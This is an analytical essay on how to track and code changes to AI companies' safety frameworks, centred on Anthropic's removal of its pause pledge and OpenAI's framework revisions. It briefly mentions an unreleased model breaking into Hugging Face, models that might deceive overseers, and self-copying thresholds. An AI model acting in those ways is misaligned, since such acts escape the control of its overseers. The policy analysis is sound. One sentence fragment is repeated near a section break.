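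Companies sometimes do this labelling themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic described the safeguards it was planning for future models and called the descriptions non-binding. Since 2026 it has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, so a critic who counted a missed goal as a broken promise would be misreading the Roadmap. But Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it, so a collector should save each version of the Roadmap to check whether that holds.

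Some of the most specific promises appear outside the frameworks. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Someone who read only the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would miss this. OpenAI made a comparable promise in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made a new kind of monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. So the collection should include launch announcements, the reports that companies publish with new models, and their statements to governments.

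Mission statements are a borderline case. OpenAI changed the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024. Earlier filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity" without being constrained by a need for financial return, while the new one mentions only ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The missing "safely" attracted most of the attention, but OpenAI's public charter had described the mission without that word since 2018, and the opening of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) still commits the company to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". The deleted phrase about financial return may matter more to someone investigating commercial pressure. Neither phrase committed OpenAI to any particular action, however, so the change should be recorded as context, not as a weakened commitment.

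Some companies make their old versions easy to find. Anthropic's policy page links to nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, and gives the date each took effect. It also offers redlines, copies that mark every change from the previous version, for version 2.2 and each update after 3.0, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two rewrites. This may be innocent, since a redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all of the text, but it leaves readers to match old clauses to new ones by hand in the versions that changed most.

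AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, preserves the text of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. A progress report that OpenAI (2025) prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 restates the framework's rule that only models with a risk score of "high" or below, after safeguards, can continue in development. OpenAI replaced the framework two months later, so the report shows how the company understood the rule shortly before changing it.

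A collector should download the documents and note the date, because web pages change for trivial reasons. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks company policies, recorded a change to the page for OpenAI's governance framework in September 2026. OpenAI had removed a heading, added a loading indicator and rearranged some links. ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as unimportant, but anyone counting alerts would have counted it as a revision.

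### Comparing the clauses

Whole documents are too large to code, so the next step is to divide each version into clauses small enough that a change can only strengthen or weaken each one. A single sentence can contain several clauses. Anthropic's rule on outside review, for example, requires an external reviewer to examine a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". One clause states this duty. Another defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A third defines significant redaction and lets the chief executive, the board or either of two other parties inside the company's governance decide that a report meets the definition. Further clauses set the reviewer's deadline and exclude reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic.

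Coders can then give each changed clause one of four codes:

- Stronger, if the new clause applies in more cases, demands more, allows fewer exceptions or leaves the company less discretion.
- Weaker, if it does the opposite. This includes replacing a definite requirement with a vague one that the company interprets.
- Clearer, if it demands the same as before and readers are less likely to misunderstand it.
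- Moved, if the same demand now appears in another document with the same force.

The last two need strict definitions, since companies tend to describe changes as clarifications. If a clause had two reasonable readings and the new wording keeps only the less demanding one, the change weakens the promise. Moving a rule can also weaken it, for example if breaking it would have blocked a launch under the old document but the new one only describes it as good practice.

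Two people should code the clauses separately. Ideally, they would see each pair in random order, without dates or the company's explanations, and decide which clause demands more before learning which is newer. This keeps a coder who expects decline from finding it in every edit. It won't work perfectly, because some phrases give away their date, but it takes little extra work.

The coders should report how often they agreed, with an allowance for luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

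κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of clauses on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Suppose they give the same code to 30 of 40 changed clauses, so p₀ is 0.75, and each uses "weaker" for 40 per cent of clauses, "clearer" for 30, "stronger" for 20 and "moved" for 10. The chance agreement is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30, and kappa is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. A value near zero would mean the codes mostly reflect who did the coding. The disagreements are worth publishing too, since they tend to fall on the clauses the company can interpret as it likes.

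### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of any framework, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. The right-hand column of the table is a first coding based on the company's own changelog. A second coder working from the full texts might overturn parts of it.

| Version | Main changes | First coding |
|---|---|---|
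| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | Baseline |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; lengthens the testing interval; replaces many specific requirements with general ones; adds internal reports | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
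| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that the security standard must stop | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ends the unconditional pledge not to train or deploy without adequate protections; adds risk reports, a roadmap and outside review | Weaker on the pledge, stronger on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines the threshold for automated AI research more precisely; confirms that Anthropic may pause voluntarily | Clearer |
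| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives an oversight trust powers over outside review | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reports on single models | Depends on the redline |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold again; limits who sees full risk reports; lets reports lag by up to 30 days; requires disclosure of redactions; lets reviewers divide a report | Mixed |

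Version 2.0 shows why one label for a whole version isn't enough. Anthropic's changelog lists eleven changes, five of which appear to weaken its commitments. Previously, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own automatically triggered stricter protections. Under version 2.0, it triggered only further tests and faster preparation of those protections. The company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after one round of tests had finished three days late. It dropped numerical details of its testing method, including a sixfold safety margin. At its lower security level, it no longer promised to protect against attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It also allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and trusted customers.

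Three changes appear to strengthen the commitments: the new threshold for AI research, the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and broader arrangements for internal criticism and outside advice. The remaining three are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance, but version 2.0 required it to make the case that a model was far from each threshold. This could be more demanding, since a lack of warning signs is no longer enough. But it also gives outsiders less to check, because there is no longer a fixed list of tests, so two careful coders could easily classify the change differently.

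The main promise remained through all of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect days before the company first applied the security standard it had just narrowed, but its opening still describes a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that keep the risk acceptable. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) uses the same words.

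In version 3.0 that promise became conditional. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The gap between plan and recommendation varies, and the firmest promises concern the smaller dangers. For models that could help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even top-tier states could steal and misuse them. Its own plan for those models mostly promises work, such as ambitious security projects and better monitoring of its internal development, without guaranteeing a particular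 level of safety.

Anthropic states this retreat plainly in the policy's introduction. But a coder who relied on shorter summaries might not notice that the central clause had changed, even if everything in them is true. The entry for version 3.0 on Anthropic's policy page calls it a comprehensive rewrite and mentions only the roadmap and the risk reports, both of which are additions. The policy's changelog doesn't list the changes for this version and refers readers to the announcement, where Anthropic (2026) begins by saying that it wants to reinforce what has worked and increase transparency and accountability.

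The later updates are smaller, but two of them affect the threshold for automated research, on which much of the policy now depends. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would raise the yearly gain to about eighty-one-fold.

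Version 3.4 also addresses a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says it would not regard the threshold as crossed, because it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. That reason is coherent, but a reader of the earlier version could reasonably have expected the threshold to apply, so "weaker" seems a better code than "clearer". The threshold also defines "highly capable" models, and the compulsory outside review and two of the clauses about competitors apply only to those models. Anthropic therefore narrowed those duties without editing the sentences that contain them, and a reader relying on a redline alone could miss the change.

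The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to code. Anthropic says the May 2026 revision tracks the threat of concern better, but that doesn't tell us whether the threshold became stricter or looser. In version 2.1, from 2025, the company asked whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It now asks whether a model could replace the scarce expert a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Replacing an expert is a higher bar than helping one, but a team with a few million dollars is less formidable than a state. Since comparing the versions doesn't settle the question either, the kind of help and the kind of user need separate codes.

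Anthropic's promise of outside review has become stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Version 3.0 gave outside review its own section, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body with a role in choosing the company's board, request a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers. These changes strengthened the promise, since review no longer depends only on management's view of a model. Version 3.4 allowed several reviewers to read different parts of a report, provided that at least one outsider reads each part. Specialists can now review the parts they know best, but no outsider has to read the whole argument and judge the overall risk. The same update guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, although the others still see a version with minimal redactions.

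### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and clauses about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company replaced it in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the new version reduces the levels to two. Before release, a model with a High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

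This is difficult to code against the rule that OpenAI had restated in Paris. Both versions allow a dangerous model to go ahead once the safeguards are good enough. The old one expressed the result as a score that a model could fail, whereas the new one requires a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. The new version also provides for a separate report on safeguards, which the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews before leadership decides. It is probably fairest to code the reports as stronger and mark the standard itself as disputed.

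The change to persuasion is clearer. OpenAI removed it from the framework and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put this change in its headline. OpenAI describes the change as a move, but it weakened the commitment, because the old framework had a persuasion score that could block a release and OpenAI mentions no equivalent in the new places. In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI lists among the risks in its governance framework. OpenAI sets no capability tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Someone who checked only whether the topic appeared would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had restored the commitment.

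On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, and a third version was in preparation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold of the existing framework. Versions are easy to confuse when a company revises a rule while applying it, so a coder should record which text was in force when each decision about Astra was made.

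In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards at each stage from research to public release. An overview like this can contain new commitments, which need to be coded. But it replaces a clause of the framework only if OpenAI says so. For example, adding paragraphs about sandboxes does not by itself repeal an earlier rule about thresholds.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. The February revision gave more detail on security and on models that might deceive their overseers. The September revision added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Opposite decisions by two large developers make it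 harder to argue that the science had settled the question, though they don't show which developer was right.

All three companies have included clauses about their rivals, but the clauses differ. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version states more broadly that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

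Anthropic, by contrast, makes no unconditional promise to meet its recommendations for the industry, but it commits to act in three situations that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their level of protection. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a manageable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

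The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's clause then leaves the original requirement in place, because the company has to confirm a change before it relaxes anything. Under Anthropic's clause, the duty to delay doesn't arise. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A coder should count that last statement as an intention, and should ask of any clause about rivals who has to prove what before the company may proceed.

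### Counting the changes

Once the clauses are coded, a sign test is the simplest way to check whether the changes tend to weaken or strengthen the promises. It ignores clauses coded as clearer or moved, and starts from the assumption that each remaining change was as likely to be weaker as stronger.

Suppose ten clauses changed in strength and eight of them became weaker. If each change was independent and equally likely to go either way, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely outcomes. Exactly eight clauses become weaker in 45 of these, nine in 10 and all ten in 1, so the chance of eight or more is 56/1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. That is suggestive, but a researcher who would as readily have reported a trend towards stronger promises should double the figure to about 11 per cent.

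Anthropic's changelog gives a less striking result. With version 3.0 left out, the first coding above yields eleven weaker changes and eight stronger ones. Five of the weaker changes and three of the stronger ones come from version 2.0. Version 2.1 adds one of each, version 2.2 adds one weaker, and version 3.2 adds three stronger, counting a new duty to brief the trust regularly. Version 3.4 adds four weaker changes and one stronger one, the duty to disclose redactions. If the two directions were equally likely, at least eleven of the nineteen changes would be weaker about 32 per cent of the time, so this count shows no sign of a trend.

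But the count is nearly useless for judging Anthropic, because it omits the most important change, the end of the unconditional pledge. That change came in version 3.0, which the changelog doesn't itemise. Even if it were included, it would count as one weakening among many, equal to letting a risk report be up to 30 days out of date. The pledge mattered more than that, because it could have stopped the company from training a model.

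The test also assumes that the changes are independent, and they aren't. Companies revise many clauses at one meeting and for one reason. If ten changes came from two decisions, each of which pushed five clauses in the same direction, the chance that all ten would be weaker is one in four, whereas the coin-toss calculation puts it at about one in a thousand. Coders can also inflate the numbers unintentionally by splitting a paragraph they dislike into more pieces. Counting each version as a single observation avoids some of these problems, but Anthropic has issued only eight revisions, and several of them strengthen some clauses and weaken others.

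A better method is for the coders to first choose the clauses that would matter at a binding moment, before they look at any changes. They would choose clauses including those that set the threshold, the protections it requires, what happens if those protections aren't ready, who decides, and who checks the decision. The coders then describe every change to these clauses in words and use the sign test, if at all, only for the other clauses. Even a lopsided result shows only the direction of the edits, not why the company made them. It might have loosened eight rules because its first draft was badly designed.

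### How others have judged the texts

In most published comparisons, one knowledgeable person reads two documents. This method has obvious weaknesses, but such readers notice things that a tally misses. For instance, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, went back to an earlier analysis of the first framework before reading the second, and warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. The main complaint is that OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets several criteria, including being measurable and "net new", so the commitments don't cover a threat that nobody can yet measure.

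Another comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives a more mixed review of the same revision. It finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes while in use inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems the more useful of the two criticisms because it identifies a missing clause. Unless the framework states the required level of confidence, a requirement to reduce a risk sufficiently can mean almost anything.

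The best-known comparison across companies is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The index has had several editions, including one in July 2026. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in several areas, including safety frameworks. In the July 2025 edition, the panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored higher than a D for its planning against existential risks.

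The index grades how good a company's practices look to a particular panel at one time, rather than how its promises have changed between versions. A company can have a weak framework that it has never loosened, or a strong one that used to be stronger. Its overall grade may also rise in the year it drops a pledge, because it answered the questionnaire more fully. The institute changes its indicators and reviewers between editions, so a difference between two grades is poor evidence that the promises changed. The sections on frameworks can still help researchers choose which clauses to examine.

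### What disclosure laws add

Until 2026 a company could change its framework without explaining why. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect that January. It applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

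New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in 2027. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to keep a safety and security framework, record how and why they change it, and give it to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI says its governance framework is the summary it publishes under the Code.

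These rules should make a coder's work easier, since they produce dated versions with reasons attached. But companies now keep a separate document for the law, which complicates the work. When OpenAI (2026) released its governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements. But it designates the governance framework as its framework under California's law. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from it.

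The duty to justify changes therefore seems to apply to the compliance document. A company could delete an ambitious promise from its voluntary policy without changing the compliance document, and it would owe the state no explanation, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply if it misdescribed the change. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to log every change to its policy and to publish new versions by the day they take effect. OpenAI allows itself more time, 30 days, to explain material changes to its governance framework, but Anthropic's board could also amend its promise.

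The two kinds of document don't always cover the same dangers. OpenAI's governance framework includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary policy for harms as severe as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definition to its compliance documents. If a promise disappears from one kind of document and a similar one appears in the other, a coder has to check that both apply to the same models and harms before recording the promise as moved.

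Compliance documents may also reveal less about the company that signs them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has released a framework template based mainly on the EU code, with sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in. METR says it doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Shared wording makes documents easier to compare, but sentences copied from a template are weak evidence of what a company's executives believe, and a later change to them may mean only that the template has changed. A coder should first compare the document with the template, then give most attention to what the company wrote itself.

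## Judging the reasons for a change: the pledge to pause

A company may weaken a promise because it has learned something, or merely because it finds the promise inconvenient. Companies nearly always give a reason for the change, and it usually sounds respectable. Six questions help to test that reason.

| Question | Suggests an ordinary revision | Suggests a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company announce and explain the change? | It shows the old and new wording and says what it gave up. | It lists the additions and leaves readers to find the loss. |
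| Does the reason rest on new information? | It cites a test result, an incident or a failed attempt. | It cites something everyone knew when the company made the promise. |
| Did the change come shortly before a binding moment? | The old rule wasn't about to cost anything. | The old rule was about to delay a launch. |
| Did the company put something of equal weight in its place? | The new rule would stop the same launches. | The new rule asks for a report or sets a goal. |
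| Who approved it? | Someone with nothing to gain from a launch could have refused. | Everyone who had a say stood to gain. |
| Would the reason have justified never making the promise? | No, because it depends on what has happened since. | Yes, it was just as good on the first day. |

The question about a replacement comes closest to settling whether a change is an ordinary revision or a retreat, because an ordinary revision has to serve the original purpose at least as well as the old text did. The other questions mostly concern motive, and a company can do badly on one of them for innocent reasons. None of these questions shows whether the change was wise, since a company may be right to retreat from a promise it should never have made.

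The most important change to apply them to came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What the pledge required

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day and level 3 the next step up in danger. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next level and the protections weren't ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would stay stopped until the protections existed. If the model had already reached the next level,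 staff would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable to have a dangerous model just because other companies had one, since that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

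Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. In version 2.2 this clause is in a footnote to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy, where few readers would look for it.

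So the pledge was never as absolute as it sounded, but Williams and Freund show that version 3.0 did more than make an existing condition more visible. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first. Under the old footnote, another company had to be there already or close to it.

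### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher's article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to such policies.

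In its announcement, Anthropic also describes what it learned from two and a half years of running the policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

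Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the protections for the higher levels looked out of reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because a pledge with empty definitions would have looked better in public but been much closer to Bellah's shell.

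Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a more uncomfortable reason. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, though he stresses that the views are his own. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which he thinks would have had little public benefit. He says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds, or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

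Karnofsky also thinks the upper targets were bad for the work itself. Anthropic made real progress against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because the target was difficult but achievable. Many teams had to cooperate, and they all knew from the policy that the goal was a priority. Keeping out state-backed hackers within two years seemed hopeless, which left a choice between attempts that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvement. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

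His argument about pressure is persuasive, but it applies to every promise that could be hard to keep. Anyone who has promised to pay when a condition is met has a reason to deny that it has been met. The usual remedy is to let somebody else decide, and an outside body could in principle have judged whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky replies that outside review is experimental, that it would expose highly sensitive material to the reviewers, and that it is hard to find people with the right expertise and no ties to Anthropic's staff. These obstacles are real, but Williams and Freund answer that the company could do more to help create suitable organisations, for example by committing to work with them.

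If the collective action argument is right and only a rule for everyone can solve the problem, they write, Anthropic should campaign harder for such a rule than it has. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked whether one already existed, since companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. That commitment is quite close to the old pledge. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because signing is voluntary and each company judges its own risks, but it makes Anthropic look less isolated than the company's account suggests.

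### Did Anthropic explain the change?

Anthropic does well on this question. It put the change in the policy's introduction, and Karnofsky answered objections at great length. Mowshowitz, who regards the change as a broken promise, still thanks the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. He thinks this shows more integrity than silently breaking the commitment later, and much more than rewriting it just before a release.

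The complaint is mainly about what Anthropic had let people believe before the change. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a sceptic objected that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the sceptic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him. After the change, Hubinger said he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed it would stay the same. That is a fair reading of his words, but I doubt many people deciding whether to join the company drew that distinction.

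 who were deciding whether to join the company drew that distinction.

The LessWrong commenter aysja argues that people made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. The company's language was inconsistent even in 2023. The policy itself used the word "commit", but another passage, quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, describes the system as one that "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

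### Was the reason new, and was a binding moment near?

Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and wrote a footnote refusing to use them as an excuse. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky calls the poor political outlook for regulation "not a very recent update" and says the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws.

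He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Three months later, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the pledge and described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". His opinion was not the company's, even though the policy was his main job, and Anthropic had barely defined the highest protections. But Anthropic was still giving the public a confident assurance while someone closely involved was arguing that it should withdraw the pledge.

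The blurred thresholds and the pressure on testers are more plausibly new information, since Anthropic discovered both by running the policy. But blurred thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones or to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as the company did when it switched on its level 3 protections, and pressure on testers is a reason to change who decides. Neither problem would require the company to drop the pledge unless the protections themselves were also unattainable.

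The timing is ambiguous. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than doing so after a model was finished. But according to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years, so the pledge could soon have constrained the company. He argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies, and that this moment might come fairly soon. An early change also gives people who relied on the promise some time to adjust.

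### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic added the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The Roadmap's goals include research into unconventional forms of security, central records of all critical AI development, and an internal method of attacking the company's safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its public bounty programme. In the Risk Reports, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies on that comparison to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe what it knows about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

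These reports could be very informative, and Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. But they doubt that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a launch would cause the same reaction as breaking a pledge to pause. The old pledge made going ahead riskier for the company, which would have faced public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators.

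Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives, though he concedes they are weaker than the prospect of having to stop training. He has some evidence that publishing affects behavior. After Anthropic published a report on its level 3 safeguards in 2025, employees discussing changes to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain those changes in the next update. This restraint is useful, but his example concerns adjustments to a filter, and stopping training costs far more.

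Karnofsky says that keeping the pledge would have conflicted with the new Roadmap, because staff need to know whether to work on achievable goals or on whatever would make the risk very low. He sees less conflict with the new Risk Reports, but expects that the people writing them would have been under constant pressure to find the company compliant. Williams and Freund suggest some smaller promises that Anthropic could have made without depending on anyone else, such as minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

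Overall, the new policy gives outsiders more information but restrains the company less. The pledge was meant to prevent Anthropic from training or deploying a dangerous model without adequate protections, and neither document does that. This is enough to call the change an open retreat, whatever one thinks of the reasons.

### Who approved it, and whether the promise was ever sound

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky describes a long and effortful process and rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. Still, everyone with a formal role is part of the company's own governance, and the trust can't veto a change. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found it astonishing that people had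 written such long replies without mentioning how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make. That financial interest is a good reason to want the consent of somebody who doesn't share it, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

Version 3.0 does improve the process for approving later decisions. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

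Anthropic does worst on the question of whether the reason for the change would have justified never making the promise. Karnofsky himself implies that it would have when he writes that he doesn't think "unilateral commitments were ever a good idea". If competition makes a lone pause pointless in 2026, it probably did in 2023 too.

A better defence, closer to the company's own account, is that in 2023 it was reasonable to bet that governments would act once the dangers became clearer, and that a strict promise by one company might have helped to bring that about. Governments did not act, so the promise no longer served that purpose. The reason for the change would then depend on events after the promise was made. But as Mowshowitz says, a company whose commitment is conditional on the actions of others should say so, and the first version's narrow emergency clause did not state this condition.

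### A smaller case: the security change of May 2025

The timing of version 2.2 looks more suspicious. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first switched on its level 3 protections. The policy's changelog lists a single change, which narrowed the group of insiders whom level 3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The company had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

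The old wording could have been expensive. If a model needed level 3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the policy required temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, the company had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

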